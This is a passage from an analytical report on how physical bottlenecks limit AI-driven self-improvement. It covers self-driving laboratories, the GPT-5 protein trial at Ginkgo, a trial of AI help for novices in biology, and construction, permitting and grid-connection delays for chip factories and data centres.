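These delays don't affect software for chips already in use. Google's new scheduling rule had been in use for more than a year when the company announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. The circuit change was still being integrated into an upcoming TPU at that point, and a year later a Google update described what may be the same circuit as part of the next generation. AlphaEvolve's software changes can therefore affect the self-improvement loop within days, while its hardware changes take years to do so.

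There is probably more to gain from software. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* reports that, as of November 2026, nobody had applied language-model agents to several common sources of waste in large data centres, including slow machines that hold up all the others and the choice of how often to save a backup during training. A training run that stops for three minutes every hour to save its state loses 5% of its time, which is the most an agent could recover.

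AI could also help a factory produce more from the machines it has. A program that detects a drifting machine a day earlier would save the wafers the machine would have spoiled in that time. In the yield example, halving the defects gave 49% more chips, far more than the 0.7% that Google gained from scheduling, and the factory wouldn't have to wait for a new chip design. But chipmakers guard their yield data closely, so outsiders can rarely tell how much of an improvement came from AI and how much from ordinary experience with a new process. To measure AI's share, a factory would have to run similar batches of wafers with and without the AI system and publish the results.

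The example closest to manufacturing in Google's 2026 update comes from Substrate, a company that works on semiconductor manufacturing. Substrate used AlphaEvolve to speed up its computational lithography, the simulations that predict how light or other radiation will print a pattern on a wafer. The software became several times as fast, which let Substrate simulate much larger areas. Better simulations could reduce the number of test wafers needed, but Google DeepMind reports only the gain in computing speed, with no figures for wafers saved or yield. AlphaEvolve did not control a working factory in this example.

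## Trials of AI in physical laboratories

Research laboratories publish more about their use of AI than chipmakers do. They face many of the same obstacles, because experiments also need machines, materials and time.

### Setting up a laboratory

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, which mixes and heats powders to make new compounds. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a Boston laboratory where the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs experiments that customers order through software.

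| Part of the work | Example | What a coding agent could do from a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing equipment | The A-Lab needs grinders and furnaces for powders; Ginkgo needs machines that dispense tiny amounts of liquid | Compare specifications and draft a layout |
| Connecting instruments | A control computer commands the A-Lab's machines over a private network | Write the control software, once someone has wired up the machines |
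| Calibrating instruments | Every Ginkgo plate includes samples with known amounts of protein | Calculate the correction, but not prepare the samples |
| Writing protocols | Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for filling and moving plates | Most of it, though only a physical run shows whether a protocol works |
| Supplying materials | Staff grew bacteria, broke them open and froze the contents | Order supplies and keep track of stock |
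| Handling samples | Robot arms move crucibles and plates; people load and unload supplies | Direct the robots |
| Safety | The A-Lab attempts only compounds that should be stable in air | Reject dangerous designs, but not clean up a spill |
| Recovering from failures | Ginkgo's staff replaced solutions in which solids had formed | Find the fault in the data and suggest a repair |

An AI agent could do much of the planning, most of the programming and some of the fault-finding. Handling objects requires a person or a robot, and in a new laboratory somebody has to install the robots first.

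In a trial at Ginkgo, OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed the experiments, and staff fixed a fault that it detected in the data. Identical mixtures on the same plate were giving very different results, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the average. The model couldn't inspect the solutions itself. Staff diluted some so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, changed others that were forming solids, and tested the new versions by hand. The typical variation fell to 17%.

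### A self-driving laboratory's cycle

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. The A-Lab's cycle has seven steps:

1. People supply a target, a compound that calculations predict to be stable.
2. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients, and another model suggests a temperature.
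3. A robot weighs and mixes the powders and puts them in a crucible.
4. A robot arm loads the crucible into one of four furnaces.
5. After the sample cools, another arm takes it to be ground up and scanned with X-rays. The crystals in the powder scatter the rays in a pattern that depends on how their atoms are arranged.
6. Software compares this pattern with the patterns expected from different compounds, and estimates how much of the sample is the target.
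7. If the target makes up half of the sample or less, an algorithm uses the result to choose a new recipe. The cycle repeats until a recipe succeeds or the algorithm runs out of options.

The last step can save experiments because the algorithm skips recipes that would lead to intermediate compounds already observed, which can cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. In one case, the algorithm also raised the yield by about 70%. The original ingredients had first formed two intermediates that would release almost no energy in turning into the target, so the reaction stalled. The algorithm found ingredients that formed a different intermediate, which would release almost ten times as much energy.

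The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. By the corrected count, it made 36 of its 57 targets. Initial recipes based on the literature produced 30 of these, so learning from failed attempts accounted for only six, though it improved the yield of three more.

Of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved slow reactions. A chemist would normally heat such a sample for longer or grind it again halfway through, but the algorithm couldn't choose either. When Szymanski and colleagues reground the failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets. Three other failures probably came from errors in the calculated stability of compounds, so better laboratory work wouldn't have helped.

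### The dispute over the A-Lab's materials

The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets, or 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new.

One of Leeman and colleagues' objections was that the A-Lab's automated X-ray analysis was unreliable. A mixture of known compounds can produce much the same X-ray pattern as a new compound, so a chemist who claims a new material has to rule out the known ones. The group found that known compounds explained many of the A-Lab's patterns better than new ones did.

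Leeman and colleagues' other main objection concerned disorder. In an ordered crystal, atoms of two metals can alternate like the white and black squares of a chessboard. If the same atoms are arranged at random, the result is a different material, and often one that chemists already know. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets assumed perfect order, and Leeman and colleagues thought that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. X-rays can often distinguish ordered from disordered versions, but they may fail when the metals have very similar numbers of electrons.

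In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, but the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Independent reviewers checked the new analysis.

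The correction withdraws the claim that attracted most attention, but it doesn't fully resolve the objection about disorder. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered, whereas Leeman and colleagues would often call that a known material. Under the looser definition, the A-Lab can still make more than half of the target compounds for which it has no recipe, which is useful. But it did not reliably identify whether it had discovered anything. This is a serious weakness in a self-driving laboratory because the software stops searching once it records a success, even if the record is wrong.

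### How many experiments the software saves

Many self-driving laboratories adjust a mixture or a process to improve one measurement. The usual method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a model to the results so far and uses it to predict the outcome of each possible experiment and the uncertainty of each prediction.

Suppose the software predicts a yield of 60%, give or take 5 points, at 800 °C, and 50%, give or take 20 points, at 950 °C. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 65 at 800 °C and 70 at 950 °C, so the laboratory tries 950 °C. If the measured yield is 45%, the uncertainty at 950 °C shrinks, and the software goes back to selecting temperatures around 800 °C.

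*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how many experiments such methods save. Its main measure, the acceleration factor, is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. The reported factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be higher when the laboratory can vary more things at once.

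The most common baseline is choosing experiments at random. A random search needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of finding one of the best 1% of mixtures, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about one half. Software that reduces the number of attempts by a factor of 6 would need about 12. This is a real saving over random search, but competent chemists don't choose experiments that way.

The few comparisons with people are less impressive. In a simulated search for the best temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the software needed 10, a factor of about 1.3. The review's only other acceleration factor involving people compares them with random search rather than with the software. In a harder task with ten variables, 50 expert chemists tried to raise the yield of a reaction. The chemists were ahead after five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best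 conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them. The software's advantage over people therefore probably grows with the complexity of the problem, but only two studies support this.

The factor also depends on the target. In one study, a laboratory looked for the toughest design for a small printed structure. The software was 18 times as efficient as a systematic search when the target was the best design from that search, and 56 times as efficient when the target was the best design the software had found. Most of the 33 factors listed in the review come from simulations or from replaying old data, and only seven come from comparing two separate sets of physical experiments.

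An acceleration factor also leaves out the time needed to build the laboratory. Suppose a team spends 180 days setting up its machines and would then need 60 days for experiments without the software. If the software cuts the experiments to 10 days, the project takes 190 days instead of 240, which is 1.26 times as fast. A second project on the same machines would skip the setup and could be six times as fast. Self-driving laboratories therefore save the most time when many projects can use the same equipment, and the least when each new question requires a new machine.

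### GPT-5 and protein production

The most substantial trial with a general-purpose language model took place at Ginkgo. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins without living cells. A technician breaks open bacteria, keeps their protein-making machinery (the lysate), and adds DNA for the desired protein along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect each other, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

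GPT-5 designed experiments on 384-well plates, usually testing 78 mixtures four times each. A program checked that the laboratory could physically carry out each design. Robots then filled the plates and kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and an instrument measured how brightly the protein glowed. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next round.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, including some outside the main series. The cost of ingredients fell by 40%, from $698 per gram of protein in the best published recipe to $422. The amount of protein per litre rose by 27%.

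Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the protocols, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and improved both the DNA and the lysate after the third round. At the same point, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper with the best published recipe. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed because they were all made at once. The trial also did not compare GPT-5 with people or simpler software using the same robots.

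The published figures show that much of the saving came from using less lysate and DNA, rather than from GPT-5's choice of minor ingredients. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost. The old recipe contained 30% lysate, while Ginkgo's standard procedure fixed it at 25% and used about 40% less DNA. Multiplying the cost per gram by the grams per litre gives about $1,676 per litre for the old recipe and $1,283 for the new one. Roughly four fifths of that fall came from lysate and DNA. The remaining saving per gram came from the higher yield, to which GPT-5's mixtures and the staff's better materials both contributed.

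The comparison with the old recipe also relies on its published results rather than a side-by-side test, so differences between laboratories could explain some of the gap.

GPT-5 still made a real contribution. Before it had seen the published recipe, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients that made that recipe work. Only two of the 480 plates in the main series had serious design errors. On one, a unit-conversion mistake left only two sugars in every well.

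OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, and six appeared clearly in a standard test.

Such a laboratory could probably run faster. The work took six months, but six 20-hour rounds would take five days if all the plates in each round were incubated together. Running plates in batches, preparation, repairs and queues for shared machines presumably took up much of the remaining time. Better planning and more robots could shorten those delays without speeding up any reaction.

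### Novices with and without AI

Most laboratories have few robots, so AI mainly helps by advising the people who do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such advice, run from June to August 2025. The trial tested whether language models help beginners acquire potentially dangerous laboratory skills, but it also measures how much a model's advice helps people do physical work.

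The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody explained the equipment or gave them instructions for the experiments. They had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

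The core sequence had three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Of the 77 participants with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, who didn't have AI. With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure the effect of AI precisely. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

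The separate tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Hong and colleagues also combined data from all the tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit for beginners and make a very large one unlikely for models of that generation.

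The models gave useful step-by-step advice on growing cells. They did worse on assembling DNA, often producing wrong sequences or recommending the wrong supplies. Participants with AI submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to hold an instrument.

Participants who used AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. By contrast, the software developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Laboratory users may revise their opinion of AI faster because dead cells are easier to notice than slow progress in programming.

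The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors with DNA sequences. It is less clear how much they would improve a beginner's manual skill. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who already know the equipment and could recognise bad advice.

### Two accounts of an enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic wrote that Claude had found a system with similar features "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

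The researchers asked Claude to look through public DNA databases for interesting, little-studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, they searched more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them down to 3,500 candidates, and wrote reports on the best 20. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein.

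Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months, but that human scientists did all the laboratory experiments. They made the system and confirmed that the repeats produce short RNA molecules. The system's function is still unknown, and outside scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

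Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* (in Russian), Mestre says he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the related RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement. The group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models.

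Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It also said Claude had not trained on users' conversations and the company's biology team had no access to them. Anthropic doesn't claim the enzyme was new. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had identified it, and Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and the additional protein.

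Both sides could be right about who came first. Mestre's work was unpublished, so Anthropic may not have known about it, and two teams analysing the same public data can easily find the same thing. The sides disagree about whether Mestre's drafts influenced Claude. An independent search of the training data for passages from those drafts could help settle this, but only Anthropic can provide access. Without that search, independent rediscovery is plausible but unproven.

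By Anthropic's own account, the 21 hours cover only searching for leads and choosing among them. The agents could produce another 20 leads by the next day, but people would still have to test them. Anthropic may try to automate the testing too. The Insider reports that the company is studying whether AI can control laboratory robots with little human involvement, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not ruled out letting Claude operate equipment.

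### When a faster laboratory speeds up AI

As with the geneticist's data, a laboratory result contributes to recursive self-improvement only if it feeds back into AI development in some way. The new enzyme system doesn't, apart from any revenue or publicity it brings Anthropic. The work at Ginkgo might feed back into biology. Smith and colleagues write that supplies, not staff, make up most of the cost of automated experiments, so cheaper protein reactions could let laboratories run more of them. That loop would be useful, but it would not include AI research.

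New chip materials could feed back into AI more directly, but they take a long time to reach production. The A-Lab makes powders, whereas a chip factory needs thin, nearly perfect films that survive every later manufacturing step. If a new insulating material took two years to find and eight more to bring into production, a self-driving laboratory that found it six times as fast would cut the total from 10 years to 8.3. The gain would be much larger if the same methods also helped engineers adapt the material for the factory, where they often have to adjust many settings at once.

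Better cooling could help sooner, because operators may be able to install it in data centres without waiting for a new chip. Suppose a data centre receives 100 megawatts and uses 20 of them for cooling. A fluid that halves the power needed for cooling frees 10 megawatts, so the chips can use 90 instead of 80. With enough spare chips, the data centre can then do 12.5% more computing. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, this one-off gain equals about five weeks of growth.

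Training data could be the fastest way for laboratory work to feed back into AI development. Smith and colleagues say their laboratory produced data on a scale "sufficient to support reinforcement learning". The measured yield could serve as the reward. Anthropic has made one team responsible for both training Claude in biology and running experiments, which could make it easier to use laboratory results for training.

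A model trained like this would mainly get better at biology. In the growth models, that raises broad capability without necessarily strengthening the core loop. The training would help AI research if it also taught the model something more general, such as when a negative result is strong enough to abandon an idea. The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked this kind of judgement. Laboratory results don't depend on another model's opinion, but they come slowly. Ginkgo's robots tested about 200 mixtures a day, while a computer that checks one program a second can check 86,400 a day.

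## Records of construction, permits and funding

A faster chip can't help AI research until there is a factory to make it and a powered building to run it in. The growth models assumed delays of up to four years for these steps. Records of real projects give more reliable numbers but rarely show why a project took as long as it did.

### How long the steps take

Sources measure construction time between different start and end points. *No Permits No Fabs*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers about 635 chip factories from 1990 to 2020 and measures from groundbreaking to production. TrendForce gives its averages by country. Exyte, which builds chip factories, counts from permits and design to the first wafers, according to Semiconductor Digest. For data centres, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) measures from the start of construction until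 a site can draw one gigawatt (GW), enough for around a million US homes.

An environmental impact statement is the most demanding review under the US National Environmental Policy Act. Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) measures the time from an agency's notice that it will prepare a statement to the final document. For power plants, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory measures the time from the developer's request to join the grid, according to the American Public Power Association. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) extends the data to the first half of 2026. The grant figure comes from the standard calendar of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The drug figure comes from an analysis by BIO, a biotechnology trade group.

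| Step | Country and period | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory, groundbreaking to production | US, 1990–2020 | 736 days (average) |
| | Taiwan, same period | 654 days (average) |
| | South Korea, same period | 620 days (average) |
| | Japan, same period | 584 days (average) |
| Chip factory, permits and design to first wafers | US, Exyte's estimate | 38 months |
| | Taiwan, one very large factory | About 20 months |
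| Large data centre, construction start to 1 GW | US, sites tracked in 2025 | 1 to 3.6 years (range) |
| Environmental impact statement | US, 2024 | 2.2 years (median) |
| | US, 2010–2024 | Under 1 year to over 13 (range) |
| Power plant, grid request to signed agreement | US, 2025 | Well over 3 years (median) |
| Power plant, grid request to operation | US, first half of 2026 | 4.8 years (median) |
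| Research grant, application to earliest start | US, NIH calendar | 7 to 10 months |
| Drug, first human trial to approval | US, 2011–2020 | 10.5 years (average) |

Adding these rows together would overstate the total time, because many of the steps overlap. But the table supports the longest delay in the growth models. Exyte's 38 months for a US factory, plus about five months to process, package and test the first chips, comes to roughly three and a half years. A new design that an existing factory can make avoids most of that delay.

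### Chip factories

The two sources differ on how far the United States lags behind Taiwan. In CSET's data, a US factory takes 13% longer to build than one in Taiwan, while in Exyte's figures it takes nearly twice as long. This is probably partly because CSET starts counting only after the builders have permission to dig. Exyte's Taiwanese figure also describes a single project, the builder's best example, which is unlikely to be typical.

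Exyte attributes the gap to slow US permitting and to US builders not working around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. AI could help with the permit applications, but night shifts depend on wages, labour rules and how much noise the neighbours will accept.

According to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*, the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues under 5% of US environmental permits, and state and local governments issue most of the rest. A single federal reform therefore can't remove most of the delay, and a single piece of software can't either unless dozens of separate agencies adopt it.

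A large factory can hold 2,000 machines, each with an average of 50 connections to utilities such as power, gases and water. If each connection took two hours, 500 fitters working 40-hour weeks would need ten weeks to make them all. People would still have to do this work, though planning software could stop them from getting in each other's way and a second shift would halve the time.

Money can hold up a factory too. TrendForce attributes the delay to Samsung's Texas plant to subsidies that had not arrived.

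### Abilene, from announcement to operation

The data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses is unusually well documented. It is part of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The developer, Crusoe, announced the first 200 megawatts (MW) on 18 July 2024 in a press release, which insideHPC published as *Crusoe to Build 200MW AI Data Center, Then Expand at 1.2 GW* (2024). Construction may already have started by then, since Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) dates the start to the second quarter of that year.

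| Date | Buildings | Power |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | Construction starts | |
| August 2024 | | Crusoe applies for a 360 MW gas plant; approval takes six days |
| December 2024 | | Crusoe orders 10 turbines; work on the gas plant starts |
| March 2025 | Crusoe expands the plan to 1.2 GW; planned start of Building 3 | |
| June 2025 | | Crusoe orders 19 more turbines |
| September 2025 | First 200 MW in use | |
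| January 2026 | | Gas plant finished |
| March 2026 | Buildings 5 to 8 have roofs but are not confirmed as running | Substation looks complete |
| September 2026 | Oracle reports six of eight buildings delivered | |
| About 1 November 2026 | Last two buildings start up, by Epoch AI's estimate | |

The dates for the permit and the turbine orders come from Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, but Lockwood dates the permit application to January 2025. The earlier date seems more likely, because Cleanview found from satellite images that construction of the gas plant began in December 2024.

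The first 200 MW took about 14 months from the announcement, and the whole site took a little over 27. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a planned construction time of one year for Building 3, so eight such buildings would take eight years if built in sequence. The site was finished sooner only because Crusoe's contractors worked on several buildings at a time while other contractors installed the turbines. OpenAI had the first buildings for more than a year before the last were ready.

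Permitting doesn't seem to have delayed the gas plant, which took six days to approve and 13 months to build. By March 2026, the plant was finished and the substation looked complete, so the slow part was probably fitting out the remaining buildings and installing their chips. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days from a finished roof to operation, but the last two buildings took nearly eight months or more. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 1 GW in July 2026, and it seems to have done so about four months late. The range in the table of durations also relies on forecasts, so it may be a little too low.

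Building a power station to save a few months can make financial sense because computing hardware loses value while it sits idle. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion. At Epoch AI's usual ratio, about $21 billion of that pays for computing hardware. If the hardware loses its value evenly over five years, leaving all of it idle for a month wastes about $350 million, more than the $292 million budgeted for Building 3 without its contents.

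Even so, Abilene adds little to the world's supply of computing. It holds the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, and Epoch AI estimates that the world had 20 million at the end of 2025. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the site supplied roughly two weeks of growth. Unlike a delay at every site at once, one late data centre therefore barely affects AI progress as a whole, although it could matter a lot to the company waiting for it.

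### Environmental review

Between 2019 and 2024, the median time to complete a US environmental impact statement fell from 3.6 years to 2.2, and the share that agencies finished within two years rose from 24% to 41%. In 2023, Congress set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend. The deadline can't explain most of the improvement, because many reviews that ended in 2024 began before it existed. The Council on Environmental Quality expects the deadline's full effect to take several more years to appear.

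The council's data don't show how much of a review's length is due to paperwork rather than other causes. An agency may stop work because the developer changed the plan, the money ran out, or a state or tribe objected, and agencies have not consistently recorded these pauses. A review that took four years might contain only one year of work. An AI system that wrote the document twice as fast would then save six months, not two years.

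The wait between the final statement and the decision does suggest delay that no rule requires. An agency must normally wait at least 30 days, but the median is 2.8 months.

About 99% of federal environmental analyses take a shorter form than the full environmental impact statement. One of these, the environmental assessment, took the US Department of Transportation an average of 9.6 months in 2021 to 2023. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. This fits Abilene well, but it fits less well when a project needs the full statement, because a two-year review could take as long as building the data centre.

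Shorter reviews can also lead to more lawsuits. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, found that agencies with short timelines, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to face litigation as other agencies. This is only a correlation, and the Forest Service may make more contentious decisions. But the trade-off still matters for planning. A company that saves six months of review but raises its risk of a two-year lawsuit by 25 percentage points gains no time on average.

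### The queue for the grid

A developer who wants to connect a power plant to the US grid has to wait in a queue while the grid operator studies how the plant would affect the network and which lines would need upgrading. Data centres join separate queues for large users, but they depend on the plants in the first queue.

Suppose a plant takes three years to get its connection agreement and two more to start running. Software that made the connection studies instant would, at best, cut the five years to two, a speed-up of 2.5 times. Developers also need land, permits, equipment, lenders and customers for the electricity, and more than 40% of capacity drops out even after the agreement is signed. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%.

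The queue peaked at nearly 2,600 GW in 2023 and had shrunk to 2,061 GW by the end of 2025, after federal regulators changed the rules and developers withdrew more than 750 GW in a single year. The median wait for plants that started operating fell from 5.5 years to 4.8 in the first half of 2026. Berkeley Lab says it is too early to know how much of this is due to the rule changes.

Requests for grid power may reveal little about which projects will be built. In 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large users for 474 GW, more than five times its record demand. About 90% of that was for data centres. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, building them all would cost nearly $13 trillion. That is almost 18 times the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned in capital spending for 2026, by a Tom's Hardware count. *Texas'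 First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) quotes the state's chief utility regulator, Thomas Gleeson, as saying that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

A 2025 Texas law requires applicants for grid connections to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. Each application now takes more work, but serious projects should get answers sooner if the requirements deter enough speculative requests.

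Companies with enough money can avoid the wait for a grid connection by using their own power plants. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will do this with gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time and raise costs. At Abilene, Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines instead of the larger combined-cycle plants that supply much of the grid. These turbines are quicker to install, but in a simple-cycle plant they burn more gas for the same electricity. Buyers also have to wait for turbine makers to fill their orders. They can pay for earlier delivery, but factory capacity limits the total supply.

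### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted grid approvals for new data centres until regulators had audited the projects. He wanted to know about their tax breaks, power and water use, effects on neighbours, and owners, according to WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). ERCOT postponed the study that would have determined how much power its first group of projects could have. Regulators expected to hold up 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centres, for several months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*. ERCOT aims to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

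The order had two large gaps, which Jacobs describes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. It did not cover projects that supply their own power and don't need the grid, or parts of the state outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. The first gap favoured developers who could afford a power plant, and probably encouraged more of them to burn gas on site.

Abbott narrowed the first gap on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres, including the air permits that gas plants need. In October, two campaign groups reported that the agency was still issuing some. The agency said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its automated electronic filing system, which had made approval faster than the government wanted, and required paper applications for staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators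 are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after Abbott's letter and more than three weeks before ERCOT's audit reports were due. Its first data-centre permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. By then Abbott had lost his re-election race to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules, as Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports. A developer planning a Texas site therefore has to estimate the length of the queue and the chance of a second pause.

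Some of the delay came from missing information. Before the pause, Texas regulators had asked 377 companies about their water and electricity use, and only 28 had answered. Once grid connections depended on the answers, 93% of 465 projects replied. An AI agent could have filled in the earlier survey in an afternoon if the companies had wanted to complete it.

Better paperwork would not have settled the argument about who should bear the burdens. Rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%, and residents elsewhere in Texas object to the noise, the demand for water and the risk of higher electricity bills. An accurate forecast of water use could shorten consultation if it showed that residents' fears were unfounded, or prolong it if it confirmed them.

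Legal rights can end construction delays as well as cause them. In May, Hill County approved the state's first moratorium on data centres. A developer sued for $100 million, and the county withdrew the moratorium a month later.

### Using AI to write and review applications

Many US grid operators are adopting AI and other automation to speed up their studies, according to the American Public Power Association. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* reports that the US Department of Energy has offered $30 million for AI tools that ease grid connection. Neither source includes measurements of the time saved. The shorter wait in 2026 isn't evidence that automation saved time either, because the rules changed over the same years.

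Much of the work suits current models. Agents can check that an application is complete, find the relevant section of a 2,000-page filing, and run a standard simulation of the network. Reviewers don't have to send back a complete application, and each return can add weeks of delay even if the correction takes an hour.

When everyone can apply with little effort, reviewers can receive more applications than they can handle. In 2025, the NIH found that one researcher had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round. The agency suspected that AI had written some of the applications it was receiving, so it limited each lead researcher to six a year and refused to consider any that AI had substantially developed. If a panel can read 1,000 applications in a round and AI helps researchers submit 3,000, the panel must take three times as long, read less carefully or use AI to read,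 and the amount of money available stays the same. The Texas queue has the same problem, although developers there didn't need AI to create it.

### A large budget and a small grant

Each of the four companies can approve a new building in a board meeting. Their planned spending for 2026 is about 15 times the annual budget of the NIH. With that much money, a company can speed up a project without any added intelligence, by ordering turbines before it has a permit, starting on the second building before testing the first, and taking an option on another site in case the neighbours object.

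A university laboratory usually can't do any of this. A researcher who applies to the NIH in early February can start work in September at the earliest, and often has to wait until December. Most applications fail. If each attempt takes nine months and has a one in five chance of success, a laboratory that submits one at a time will wait almost four years for a grant on average, which is why researchers submit several applications at once and spend so much time writing them.

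In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US research institutions and funding agencies, researchers estimated that they spent about 44% of their time on federally funded projects on administration. If AI halved that, the time left for research would rise from 56% to 78%, or about 1.4 times as much. The true figure may differ, since METR's first trial showed how wrong people can be about where their time goes. Even so, this gain requires no new discovery and is one of the larger ones AI could offer an ordinary laboratory.

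Funders can also decide faster. In 2020 Fast Grants, a private fund for Covid-19 research, aimed to answer applicants within 48 hours. It could do this partly because it gave small sums, asked short questions and accepted that some projects would fail. An agency that spends taxpayers' money takes longer because it has to justify its choices to people who may dislike them.

### Ethics, biosafety and clinical trials

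US researchers generally need approval from an ethics committee before experimenting on people. Genetic engineering may also need review by a biosafety committee. Under the NIH's guidelines, researchers can begin some low-risk experiments as soon as they notify the biosafety committee, but they need its approval before starting riskier ones.

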